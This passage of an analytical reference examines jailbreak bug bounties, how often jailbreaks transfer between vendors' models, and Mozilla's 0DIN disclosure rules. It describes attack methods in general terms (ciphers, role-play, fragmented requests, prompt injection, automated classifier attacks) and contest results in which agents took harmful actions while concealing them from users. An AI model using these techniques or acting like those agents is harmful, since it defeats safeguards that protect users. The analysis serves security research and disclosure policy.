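The rate of high-risk jailbreaks fell from about 19 per million attempts to about 5, but the lower figure is based on a single jailbreak found in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate, that many attempts would have produced about four, so luck could explain part of the difference. Anthropic also changed the test before the two-stage round, replacing four of the eight questions and raising the top reward to $35,000. The results suggest that the safeguards improved but don't show by how much.

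They also show that a bounty can miss jailbreaks. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic has described similar discoveries by two government bodies that test AI models, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). One of their automated systems repeatedly refined a weaker jailbreak until it became an effective universal one. So a bounty may find nothing because the system is strong or because the most capable attackers did not take part.

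The results for Fable 5 need the same caution. SC Media took its figures from the model's system card, the developer's report on its abilities and risks. A public bounty produced no universal jailbreak in about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours, though it did produce two that worked only on particular tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Shortly after the launch in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have broken them with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic did accept that the Amazon researchers' technique, which came the same month, was a problem. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the successor model,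 Fable 5.1.

Anthropic relies on these results when it judges its own risks. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists bug bounties among the ways the company assesses its classifiers, and it rates the risk of Claude helping someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as very low but not negligible. Outsiders can't rerun the bounties, so they must largely trust Anthropic's grading of the jailbreaks.

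### No results in OpenAI's announcements

OpenAI did not report in any of its four announcements of its biology challenges how many people took part, how many attempts they made or whether anyone won, though it may discuss this in the system cards for its models. Participants cannot supply this information, because the NDAs might have barred a winner from even saying that she had won.

OpenAI may have doubled its prize to $50,000 because nobody had won and it wanted people to try harder, or because people were winning and it wanted more reports. A rival can use Anthropic's figures to estimate roughly how long a skilled attacker needs to break one set of classifiers, but OpenAI's announcements don't include enough information to do the same.

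### What a rival could have tested

Company B, the competitor in the hypothetical case, could have read everything that Anthropic and OpenAI published.

| Challenge | What the published accounts reveal about the attacks | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 prototype | Techniques by general kind, and two ways of exploiting the grading | Most of the 113 reports |
| Anthropic, 2025 demonstration | Four general kinds (ciphers, role-play, harmless words in place of dangerous ones, prompt injection) and the winners' names | The winning prompts |
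| Anthropic, bounty up to May 2025 | That people had found several jailbreaks and Anthropic could fix them | The number, the kinds and the prompts |
| Anthropic, four systems | Two general kinds (fragmented requests and disguised answers), with illustrations, and a classifier design that counters them | The prompts that worked |
| OpenAI, biology challenges | Nothing | Everything, including whether anyone succeeded |

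B could not have repeated any of the winning attacks from this material. Its engineers could have written their own attacks of each general kind, but if an afternoon's attempts failed, they would not have known whether the winning versions would have failed too. Role-play and ciphers were familiar ideas long before the demonstration, and the winners still needed 33 hours or more, with constant feedback, to turn such ideas into working attacks.

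The winners' names might have been more useful to B than the descriptions, because B could have written to the winners with questions. But Anthropic had asked participants to follow its disclosure policy, and it isn't clear how much they could have said.

Anthropic's defensive lessons were easier to reuse. B could have copied the idea of a classifier that reads the question and the answer together, even without seeing a working jailbreak. Another lesson helps B much less because it starts from a reported jailbreak, which B doesn't have. In its safeguards report, Anthropic describes asking a language model to write many variations on a reported jailbreak and then training the classifier on them. In a test on about 16,000 earlier prompts, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but it also led to more refusals of harmless biology questions. Building the new classifier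 took 30 to 40 minutes.

How much Ines's NDA hurts B depends on B's own defenses. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that many publicly known universal jailbreaks could get around the refusals of most AI models without classifiers. If B's model is one of those, B already has a serious problem, and Ines's silence about one more technique makes little difference. The NDA matters more if B has good classifiers. In the 2024 test, none of the successful attacks used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers, so the techniques that got through were probably more specialized. The government testers also adapted their methods to Anthropic's particular defenses. Attacks that specialized may be less likely to work on B's model, but that is a guess.

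In its safety case, Anthropic considered it unlikely that an attacker would find a highly effective universal jailbreak and keep it secret for long, because bounty participants, other red teamers or people who post jailbreaks online would soon find it too. That argument depends on rediscovery being common. If it is, an attacker may also rediscover Ines's technique while her NDA stops her from telling B. Anthropic is protected because somebody is likely to report the jailbreak to it, but nobody has promised to tell B. The assumption that rediscovery is common is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later draft scale, which scores confidential jailbreaks zero for discoverability.

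The published results don't show whether B was ever exposed. All of them come from attacks on Claude, and none includes an attempt to use a successful jailbreak on another company's model. (Some contests cover several companies' models, but they are separate from these searches.) Participants spent some 3,700 hours on the 2025 demonstration, whereas trying the four winners' techniques on a few other models would probably have taken days at most. Anthropic might have needed the other companies' permission to send such prompts to their systems, though.

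## Experiments on whether a jailbreak works on other companies' models

The companies' published bounty results cover only attacks on their own models, so they don't show whether a jailbreak transfers to another company's models. Mindgard's jailbreak worked on both ChatGPT and Grok, so transfer does happen, but one case can't establish how often. Researchers have measured transfer rates since 2023 and found anything from nearly zero to over 80%. The rate depends heavily on which model the attackers broke first and on how the researchers count successes.

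### What a transfer rate measures

The transfer rate from model A to model B is the share of the jailbreaks that succeed on A that also succeed on B:

transfer rate from A to B = (jailbreaks that succeed on both) ÷ (jailbreaks that succeed on A)

In an invented example, testers try the same 100 jailbreaks on three companies' models. Ten work on model A, which has the best defenses, while 40 work on model B and 50 on model C.

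| Jailbreaks that succeed on | Also succeed on A | Also succeed on B | Also succeed on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10) | – | 6 (60%) | 8 (80%) |
| B (40) | 6 (15%) | – | 30 (75%) |
| C (50) | 8 (16%) | 30 (60%) | – |

Ten jailbreaks work on model A, 40 work on model B, and six work on both. So 60% of the jailbreaks that work on A also work on B, but only 15% of those that work on B also work on A. A jailbreak that works on the best-defended model will often work on the others, while one that works on a weakly defended model seldom works on a strong one. The hypothetical researcher Ines's NDA therefore matters more to rivals if she has broken the best-defended model on the market than if she has broken the worst.

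A transfer rate also needs a baseline, which is the share of all tested jailbreaks that work on the second model. 40 of the 100 jailbreaks work on B's model, so learning that a jailbreak works on A's model raises its chance of working on B's only from 40% to 60%.

Researchers don't all use this definition. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", 2026), a review of jailbreak research, counts every prompt written for the first model, including those that failed there. It divides the success rate on the second model by the success rate on the first to get a transfer ratio. If someone had written all 100 of the example's jailbreaks for A, the ratio from A to B would be 40% divided by 10%, or 4. Three of the 13 kinds of attack in the review had an average ratio above 1, probably because the prompts failed on a model with strong defenses but worked on one with weak defenses.

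### The 2023 demonstration

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was the first large demonstration of jailbreaks transferring between companies' models. It is now mostly of historical interest, since the commercial models it tested are several generations old. The researchers used an automated search to find strings of text that made a model less likely to refuse a harmful request. They ran the search on open models, which anyone can download, and mainly on Vicuna, whose developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. They then tested the strings on commercial models with 388 harmful requests.

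| Model | Success with no attack | Best single string built on Vicuna | At least one of several strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 31.7% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as a success if any of the strings worked. That suits an attacker who can keep trying, but it overstates how well any one jailbreak transfers. Almost all the attacks failed on Claude 2. The researchers suspected that a filter on Claude's chat site, which screened requests before they reached the model, also reduced their success there.

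Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. No contract with any vendor prevented them from doing so. Under Anthropic's published terms, Ines could not do the same without the company's consent.

### Later tests on chat models

Later studies have found lower success rates on the better-defended commercial models. *JailBound* (2026) reports attacks that researchers built on one open model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, then tried unchanged on other companies' models. The attacks succeeded 36.2% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates were a little over 40% on two small open models from Meta and Google. These attacks went from a weaker model to stronger ones, the difficult direction in the invented example. The rates are high enough to worry a vendor whose safeguards consist mainly of refusal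 training.

The review's researchers wrote attacks of 13 kinds against four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tried them on three open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. Average success on those three ranged from about 4% for ciphers to 43% for one form of automated search. Because the experiment didn't try the attacks on closed commercial models, it doesn't show whether a jailbreak of Claude works on ChatGPT.

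Jailbreaks seem to transfer better between models from the same developer. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) found that attacks tuned on a small model transferred quite well to larger models in the same family, and that some transferred between different companies' open models.

### The Gray Swan competitions

The largest multi-vendor tests come from public contests run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with sponsorship from UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models from eight companies, for a prize pool of $171,800. The models acted as agents in 44 simulated jobs, such as a clerk with access to medical records, and participants tried to make them break the rules of the job. Automated judges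 first decided whether an attempt had succeeded, and experts at AISI heard appeals.

Many of these attacks were not jailbreaks in the sense used here. Attacks in which participants spoke to the agent directly, as a jailbreaker does, succeeded 5.7% of the time. Prompt injections, which hid instructions in material the agent would read, succeeded 27.1% of the time. Direct requests for prohibited content, which come closest to an ordinary jailbreak, succeeded 4.8% of the time.

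Gray Swan then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and the least robust models were vulnerable to attacks developed on many others. Models from the same company shared weaknesses, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The attacks also worked on two models that had not taken part, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini.

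*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second contest, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

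The researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The results depended on where each attack had first succeeded.

| Attacks that had succeeded on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | At least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on every one |
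| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

The first row comes closest to answering the question about Ines, because it shows how often attacks on the hardest target also work on other companies' models. However, it covers only 44 attacks. If 44% of them succeed, the 95% interval from chance alone is roughly 30% to 59%. The true uncertainty is larger because a few skilled people wrote a large share of the contest's successful attacks.

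Dziemian and colleagues conclude that attacks on robust models exploit deeper weaknesses, which many models share. They may be right, but the difference in transfer rates between the two directions is weak evidence for it. The invented example has the same pattern with no assumption about why the jailbreaks work. The number of attacks that work on both models is the same in either direction, so the transfer rate is always higher from the model that fewer attacks can break.

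A group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by one participant, is better evidence of shared weaknesses. The attacks told the agent that it was in a simulation, and they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One person can evidently find a technique that concerns most of the industry.

Gray Swan gave each partner lab only the data on its own models and on open models, while UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, received everything. Read literally, this means that OpenAI didn't receive the attacks that participants had found on Opus 4.5, although at least 44% of them also worked on OpenAI's models. However, Gray Swan may have counted the reruns on OpenAI's models as data on those models, and it offers to run the full set against a model on request. It publicly released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen and on no closed model, so it used the transfer results to decide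 what was safe to publish.

The contest has since become a regular event, with rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection's report on its own model.

### Why jailbreaks transfer

Zou and colleagues offered two possible explanations for why their strings worked on other models. The first was that Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers, and earlier work on image recognition had found that attacks transfer well between a model and its imitators. But the strings also worked to some degree on Claude and Google's Bard, which Vicuna did not imitate, so the researchers thought some transfer might be normal among models that learn from similar text. They suggested building imitations of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether attacks would transfer better to those models.

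Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran a version of this test on open models. They first measured transfer among 20 models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, or 380 pairs counting each direction separately. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, collected ten answers from every model to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts, and had an automated judge score the answers from 0 to 1. A jailbreak's strength on a model was its average score there. It succeeded on a second model if its highest-scoring answer from that model scored at least 0.5.

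They also measured how similarly two models represent text internally. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed its 100 neighbors, the other prompts that a model represents most similarly to it. The similarity score is the number of prompt-neighbor pairs that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in either. If two models agree on 50 of every 100 neighbors, the score is 50 ÷ 150, or about 0.33.

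Jailbreaks that were strong on one model were more likely to succeed on another, and a jailbreak's strength predicted this success better when the two models were similar. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so similarity can't fully explain transfer.

The researchers then made models more alike by training one to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. They also trained the imitator on examples of its own refusals so that it would still refuse. For one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbors in every 100 to about 59. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then worked more often on the model it had imitated. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the similarity themselves, but they did so for only three pairs of fairly small models, and imitation may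 change more than internal similarity.

*One Leak Away* (2025) reports that, for models derived from Meta's Llama 2, researchers could use the parent model's internal representations to predict whether a jailbreak would transfer to a new descendant, with an accuracy of around 75% or higher. The homework firm in the hypothetical case could therefore inherit a weakness from B's model even if it trained its own version.

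*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that attacks on a model's input text can transfer to other models, but attacks that act directly on its internal representations do not. Two models can have similar representations that are not interchangeable. A jailbreak made of ordinary text can be tried on any company's chatbot, which is one reason reports of such jailbreaks may concern several vendors.

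Nobody outside companies A and B can compute how similar their models are, because both keep the internal representations secret. In principle, the companies could take a set of harmless prompts and compare which ones each model represents most similarly, without exchanging any jailbreaks. This might tell them how often they should warn each other.

### How far to trust the rates

Some published transfer rates are probably too high. Angell and colleagues found that weaker automated judges often count an answer as a success when the model did not refuse but gave nothing harmful, so studies that use such judges greatly overestimate transfer. Their own judge was stricter but was also a language model. Gray Swan's second contest relied partly on a model's scores too, although in most scenarios a program also checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action.

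Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for others. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore come from people deliberately writing attacks for many models, which a bounty hunter with one target has less reason to do.

Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model, which probably makes the rates too low. Attacks did not always succeed when rerun even on the model they had originally worked on, so an attack that failed once on a rival's model might succeed on a later try. Reruns on the Claude and GPT models succeeded at least 50% of the time, so a transfer rate of 44% is not much of a decline.

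All 2,679 attacks had already succeeded on at least one model, so their success rates are far higher than those for all attempts. The rates therefore overstate how often an average attack succeeds. This matters less for judging NDAs, because bounties only buy jailbreaks that worked. Most of the selected attacks came from the less robust models, so an average over the whole set understates the danger from an attack that succeeded on a robust one.

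The models are a more serious limit. The newest Claude model in these results is Opus 4.5, which is older than Fable 5, and rates can change quickly from one version to the next. In the Gray Swan reruns, 45% of attacks succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. (Mozilla's 0DIN has tried old jailbreaks on new Claude models, which is transfer over time and not between companies.)

The second contest also excluded classifiers, the defenses that matter most for the best-paid bounties. Gray Swan asked vendors that run them by default to switch them off, so a company's actual product might have blocked many of the attacks that transferred. Reflection says it is sponsoring a public bounty with other labs. That bounty may come closer to real conditions because its targets are agents running in production software, but it too concerns prompt injection.

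### Jailbreaks built against one company's classifier

Most experiments so far have tested jailbreaks that defeat refusal training. The highest bounties are for jailbreaks that also get past a company's classifier, and these plausibly transfer less. Companies train refusals in similar ways, but each writes its own rules for its classifier and trains it on its own examples. An attacker who finds a gap in one company's classifier may therefore learn nothing useful about another's.

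As Zou and colleagues continued their search for jailbreak strings, success on other companies' models rose at first and then fell, apparently because the strings had become too specialized to the models used in the search. This is indirect evidence that a jailbreak someone has refined for 30 hours or more against one classifier could be specialized in the same way.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes a fully automated method, developed by UK AISI, for producing universal jailbreaks. The method succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers and the classifier that screens inputs to OpenAI's GPT-5, but the researchers developed a separate attack for each company. The attack on Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries and cost $330, and the one on OpenAI's took 800,000 queries and cost $210. UK AISI believes the method is the first automated attack to succeed against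 Anthropic's classifiers.

The general method therefore worked on both companies' systems, but these results don't show whether the prompts produced for one would have worked on the other. Attacks tuned on a single question did work on many other questions to the same system, which makes them universal but doesn't show that they transfer between companies. Ines's report might contain both a finished prompt and an idea for finding such prompts, and B might need to know about the idea even if the prompt doesn't work on its system.

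Automation also makes transfer less important to an attacker, who can build a new jailbreak for each company's model for a few hundred dollars. But this takes many queries, so a vendor may notice if it watches for accounts that repeatedly trigger its classifier.

*STACK* (2025), a study of attacks on layered defenses, comes closest to measuring transfer between classifiers. In these defenses, one classifier checks the request and another checks the answer. The researchers built an attack against classifiers based on Alibaba's Qwen3 and then tried it on classifiers based on Google's Gemma 2. It succeeded on 33% of harmful requests, compared with 71% for an attack built directly against the second system.

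Dividing 33 by 71 gives about 0.46. This differs from the review's transfer ratio because it compares two attacks on one target, but both roughly measure how much less effective an attack is when used on another model. The average ratios in the review, which mostly concern refusal training, ranged from 0.14 to 2.62, with a median of 0.62. On this rough comparison, the attack on classifiers transferred somewhat worse than the typical attack on refusals but well within the usual range. The experiment gives only modest support to the view that jailbreaks of classifiers hardly transfer.

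Its setup differs from a real case in several ways. Both sets of classifiers were general language models following written instructions, whereas Anthropic trains its classifiers for the job. The researchers chose which attacks to use by testing them against each part of the second system separately, which a real attacker could rarely do. They also allowed 40 attempts and attacked the underlying model separately, so only the part of the attack that dealt with the classifiers had to transfer.

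If company B has no classifier, Ines's jailbreak has to overcome only B's refusal training. The part she designed for A's classifier may be unnecessary, and it could make the jailbreak fail, for example if it relies on a disguise that B's model doesn't understand.

A direct test would try bounty-winning jailbreaks several times each on other companies' guarded products. Anthropic's published tests of its four successive systems produced 21 high-risk jailbreaks, which would be enough for a first estimate. If five of them worked on a rival's product, the transfer rate would be 24%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 45%. That interval is wide, but it would at least show whether transfer is rare or common.

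## Mozilla's 0DIN: its rules and its published record

Mozilla's 0DIN buys reports about many developers' models, notifies the developers, and sells the reports to subscribers before making them public. Because it holds the jailbreaks and is free to try them elsewhere, it can test whether a jailbreak of one company's model works on another company's product. The name is short for 0Day Investigative Network, and a zero-day is a flaw that the vendor has had no time to fix. 0DIN's *Privacy Notice* (2025) identifies Mozilla Corporation as the owner and operator.

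The program was still running at the end of 2026. Its current terms, dated October 2, were on its website on December 1, and 0DIN was inviting submissions on its *AI Bug Bounty* page in November. On September 11, Mozilla paused a separate program, the *Web and Services Bug Bounty Program*, which covers Mozilla's own websites and is due to reopen in early 2027.

### From abstract to payment

Suppose Ines, the researcher in the hypothetical case, has signed nothing with company A and takes her jailbreak to 0DIN instead. 0DIN recommends that she first submit an abstract that describes the flaw in general terms and lists the models it affects. Within three business days, 0DIN tells her whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what it would pay. If the price seems low, she can stop there without revealing her technique.

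If she goes on, she submits the full details, and 0DIN tries to validate them within two weeks, or longer if the report is complex or the team is busy. She has to keep the submission confidential during those two weeks. If she and 0DIN then agree on a contract, she has to keep the submission confidential until 0DIN publishes the flaw. 0DIN promises to pay her within 30 days of the agreement, provided she shows a passport or similar identification and completes a US tax form.

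If she refuses the contract, only the two-week duty seems to bind her, and she could then warn company B or publish. Mozilla would still have permission to use what she sent, because its website terms apply to every submission.

0DIN also pays some people who were not the first to report a flaw. For a low-severity flaw, the first finder gets the full reward, the second gets half and the third gets a fifth. For anything more serious, everyone who reports the same flaw within seven days of the first report shares the reward. 0DIN must therefore know how often researchers independently send it the same jailbreak. That would be good evidence on how common rediscovery is, but 0DIN does not seem to publish it.

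The terms make it hard to sell a jailbreak to both 0DIN and a lab, so a finder has to choose her buyer at the start. 0DIN buys only flaws that nobody has reported or made public, so Ines would probably be too late if she had already told A. It also turns away anyone who has a business relationship with the company whose model they are reporting, and a paid participant in A's own program might count. Anthropic's NDA also blocks selling to both.

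After signing the contract with Ines, 0DIN tries to contact the affected vendor. It looks for a registered security contact on the vendor's website and, if there is none, writes to five standard mailboxes, such as those for security and customer support. The vendor first receives an overview and can then opt in to receive the full report. The Zero Day Initiative sends vendors the full report without requiring them to opt in. With only an overview, B's engineers would know that a problem exists but might be unable to find it. 0DIN's terms mention no fee for opting in and don't cover what happens if a vendor declines.

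0DIN's terms refer to "the affected vendor" in the singular, although a jailbreak can work on models from more than one vendor. 0DIN presumably contacts each of them, since it records the affected models for every report. It does not promise to test a jailbreak on models the finder did not list, but it has a commercial reason to do so because its subscribers are buying information about many models.

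### What 0DIN buys and what it pays

In June 2026, 0DIN's *Program Scope* listed 41 models and products from 14 organizations, plus a category for others. OpenAI had 12 entries and Anthropic nine. It set out these rewards for flaws in models:

| Kind of flaw | Reward |
|---|---|
| Working out a closed model's internal parameters | $15,000 |
| Planting harmful or misleading data in what a model reads or produces | $5,000 |
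| Escaping the restricted environment in which a model runs code | $2,500 |
| Guardrail jailbreak | $500 to $1,000 |
| Extracting a model's hidden instructions | $100 |

0DIN uses the term "guardrail jailbreak" for what this reference calls a jailbreak. For applications built on a model, 0DIN pays when an attacker's prompt leads to unauthorized access, data changes or code execution.

0DIN's other pages give different prices. Under the October terms, a guardrail jailbreak can rate anywhere from low to high severity, which would allow up to $5,000. In November, 0DIN described a low-severity flaw, worth $500, as a single exchange that gets past a refusal. It placed attacks "reproducible across models from different providers" in the medium tier, worth $2,500, and "model-jailbreak chains", a term it did not define, in the top tier. 0DIN decides every reward at its discretion, so these figures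 are a guide at best. The medium tier offers a set reward for attacks that transfer between providers' models, which no lab's published terms do.

For every Claude model on the June list, 0DIN refused reports of jailbreaks that produce information about illegal drugs, and for Grok it also refused those that reproduce copyrighted text. It gave no reason, but it may have received too many such reports, or the vendors may not have considered these jailbreaks worth fixing.

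0DIN's advertised prices are far lower than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but the labs pay for universal jailbreaks that also get past a classifier, which can take days to find. A report to 0DIN can concern a single kind of forbidden answer from a model with no classifier. The labs' figures are also maximums that few people receive. A practiced researcher who regularly sends 0DIN $500 jailbreaks might earn more per hour than the average participant in Anthropic's 2024 test, though 0DIN does not report its researchers' hourly earnings.

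Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a universal biology jailbreak of Claude, while 0DIN would pay $1,000 at its June prices. Even 0DIN's top tier pays less than half of Anthropic's maximum. The jailbreaks that would worry B most are therefore likely to go to a single vendor under an NDA, while 0DIN receives the more ordinary ones. 0DIN matters more for models whose developers pay nothing for jailbreaks. The June list includes Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and 0DIN may be the best legitimate buyer for jailbreaks of those models.

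### Two rules for publication

If the flaw is in an application, 0DIN follows disclosure deadlines much like those for software flaws. A vendor that responds has up to 120 days to fix the flaw before 0DIN publishes it. If 0DIN fails to reach the vendor after three attempts over two weeks, it publishes within 30 days.

0DIN sets no deadline for publishing flaws in models, including jailbreaks. It publishes once it determines, "in our sole discretion", that the flaw "no longer materially impacts mainstream models". It does not define "materially" or "mainstream", or explain whether the flaw must stop working on every mainstream model or only on most of them.

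Suppose Ines's jailbreak works on the models of companies A, B and C. A and B fix it within a month, but C ignores 0DIN's messages. Under the strict reading, if C's model is mainstream, 0DIN keeps the report hidden for as long as C does nothing. C's customers have the most reason to want a warning, but they get none unless they subscribe. C also has little reason to hurry, because the terms set no penalty for ignoring a jailbreak, whereas a vendor that ignores a report about an application can expect it to be published within weeks. The Zero Day Initiative gave up open-ended secrecy in 2010 because of vendors like C.

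0DIN has a decent defense, since the disclosure deadlines used for software flaws don't suit jailbreaks well. Publishing every jailbreak after 120 days would give many people attacks they could use and might not lead to many fixes. That is a reason to withhold the prompts, but a weaker reason to withhold a short warning that names the affected models. Most of what 0DIN eventually releases is that kind of short description anyway.

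The open-ended rule also binds the finder. Ines has promised to keep quiet until 0DIN publishes, which it may never do for a model flaw, so her silence could last as long as it would under Anthropic's terms. She is still better off with 0DIN in two ways. 0DIN has promised to try to tell the affected vendor, whereas Anthropic has made no such commitment about B. Her duty also ends if 0DIN publishes, while Anthropic's ban covers even resolved jailbreaks.

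It is unclear whether model flaws ever had a deadline. 0DIN keeps an archive of superseded terms, according to its August 2026 overview, but the current terms give the date of the latest update without listing the changes. In its list of published reports, 0DIN called the document the "Research Terms and Disclosure Policy" that August and the "Bug Bounty Program Terms and Conditions" in October, although it was already using the second name in the August overview. The program's stated purpose has hardly changed since the July 2025 privacy notice. 0DIN promises to notify researchers it has worked with when the terms change, but it does not promise to keep the old conditions for reports it has already bought.

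### Who sees a report, and when

0DIN started selling its reports in July 2025. *ODIN Product Launch* (Figueroa, 2025) introduced a subscriber feed of new jailbreaks and a scanner that tries them against a customer's own system. Figueroa, then head of 0DIN, promised that a jailbreak would reach the feed "within hours" of validation by the company's own researchers. The feed was called the *Jailbreak Feed* in May 2026 and is now called the Threat Feed.

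A full entry in the 0DIN feed names the affected models and includes the prompts, the models' responses, test scores showing how reliably the attack works, and an explanation of why it succeeds. It can also include rules for detecting the attack in a customer's traffic. How much of an entry someone can see depends on who they are.

| Who | What they get | When |
|---|---|---|
| Affected vendor | An overview, then the full report if it opts in | After 0DIN's contract with the finder |
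| Paying subscriber (Team or Enterprise plan) | Prompts and responses, bulk export and automated access | Within hours of validation, according to the 2025 launch post |
| Free subscriber | A dashboard, basic data about each report and some packs of test prompts | Not specified |
| Everyone else | A short description, with full prompts for a small selection | When 0DIN decides that the flaw no longer matters |

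The order of the first two rows is a problem for B. If 0DIN handles bounty reports as quickly as the launch post promised, a subscriber could have the working prompt before B has answered its e-mail. 0DIN advertises the hidden reports as "The same reports that vendors are using to patch their systems!", which suggests that subscribers and vendors receive them at about the same time. The researchers' terms don't mention the feed, so they leave the question open. The bounty page does warn researchers that every valid submission becomes a test, a "customer finding" or a signal for evaluating models.

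0DIN offers detection rules and also gives paying subscribers the attack itself. It could in principle sell protection alone, as Trend Micro does with its encrypted filters, but some subscribers need the attack. A company that wants to know whether its own chatbot is vulnerable has to try the prompt, because it can't see inside the underlying model.

Anyone with a paid key can also download the whole feed through PyRIT, Microsoft's free toolkit for testing AI systems by attacking them. *The 0DIN Threat Feed, Live Inside Microsoft PyRIT* (Thal, 2026) describes the connection, and a Microsoft engineer who leads PyRIT's development built it. In June 2026 the feed held more than 800 reports and 1,300 sample prompts, and the tool keeps a local copy. This is convenient for testers, but one careless customer could leak the whole feed.

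Since May 2026, 0DIN has released its published reports every week as a dataset that anyone can reuse, according to Thal (2026) in *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective*. Most records contain a description, the affected model and the finder's name, and a "small, vetted allowlist" of records also includes the prompts. Mozilla announced a free version of the scanner in *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, with 179 general tests and six taken from bounty reports. Customers of the paid version get nearly 500 tests based on reports that 0DIN hasn't yet published.

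Mozilla said it released the free version because locking up its tools would make 0DIN "marginally stronger while leaving the broader internet weaker." The same argument could apply to the 500 tests it kept for customers. Mozilla might reply that those customers fund the bounties paid to researchers, and that without bounties there would be fewer reports to share.

### 92 published, 795 hidden

The top of 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* gives a count of both kinds of report and offers customers "hundreds of days of early access" to the hidden ones. Three stored copies of the page from 2026 have these counts:

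| Date of copy | Public | Hidden | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 92 | 767 | 89% |
| October 24 | 92 | 790 | 90% |
| October 29 | 92 | 795 | 90% |

The dates may be unreliable, because a search index gave different ones for the October copies. The hidden count rose by 23 between August and October 24, then by five in the next five days, so either reports were arriving faster by late October or one of the dates is wrong. The counts come from 0DIN, and the newest are 92 and 795.

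0DIN added 28 hidden reports over this period and, judging by the totals, published none. Some pause is natural, because a program that keeps buying jailbreaks will always have recent ones it hasn't published. Publications may also come in batches, since the release of one new model can make dozens of old jailbreaks obsolete at once. But if customers get early access for hundreds of days, many of these reports must stay hidden for most of a year or longer.

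The three copies of the list each show summaries of ten published reports. All 30 describe low-severity guardrail jailbreaks that affected several models and used familiar techniques, such as role-play, false professional pretexts and disguised text. Low-severity jailbreaks can still work well. 0DIN gave 13 of the 30 a maximum score of 100 on its own scale, which measures how much prohibited content an answer contains.

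0DIN's August overview gives the titles of 31 published reports, and 29 of them describe an attack on multiple models. The other two concern Grok and an assistant from the French developer Mistral. One summary on 0DIN's October 24 list names Grok and models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, so that jailbreak affected four companies. Most summaries don't name the models, so some of the 29 attacks may affect several models from one company. 0DIN may also prefer to publish broad attacks. With those reservations, its list suggests that a jailbreak good enough to sell usually affects more than one vendor, at least when the models have no protection stronger than refusal training.

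The November page puts attacks that work across providers in the $2,500 tier. By that rule, at least the jailbreak of four companies' models should have been rated medium, but 0DIN rated it low. 0DIN may have introduced the tier after grading these reports. If it still grades this way, it mostly doesn't pay the extra money its rules offer for attacks that transfer.

We can learn little about the other 795 from the public list. They are the jailbreaks that 0DIN believes still work somewhere important, plus any it has not got around to releasing, and they could well be more serious than the published ones. They also come disproportionately from a few people. By November, 0DIN's five most prolific contributors had sent 397 submissions, 157 of them from one contributor, though 0DIN does not accept everything.

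### Known jailbreaks on new Claude models

0DIN keeps every jailbreak it buys, so it can try old jailbreaks on each new model, which a finder under an NDA cannot do. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported how many known jailbreaks worked on three successive Claude models: 130 on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

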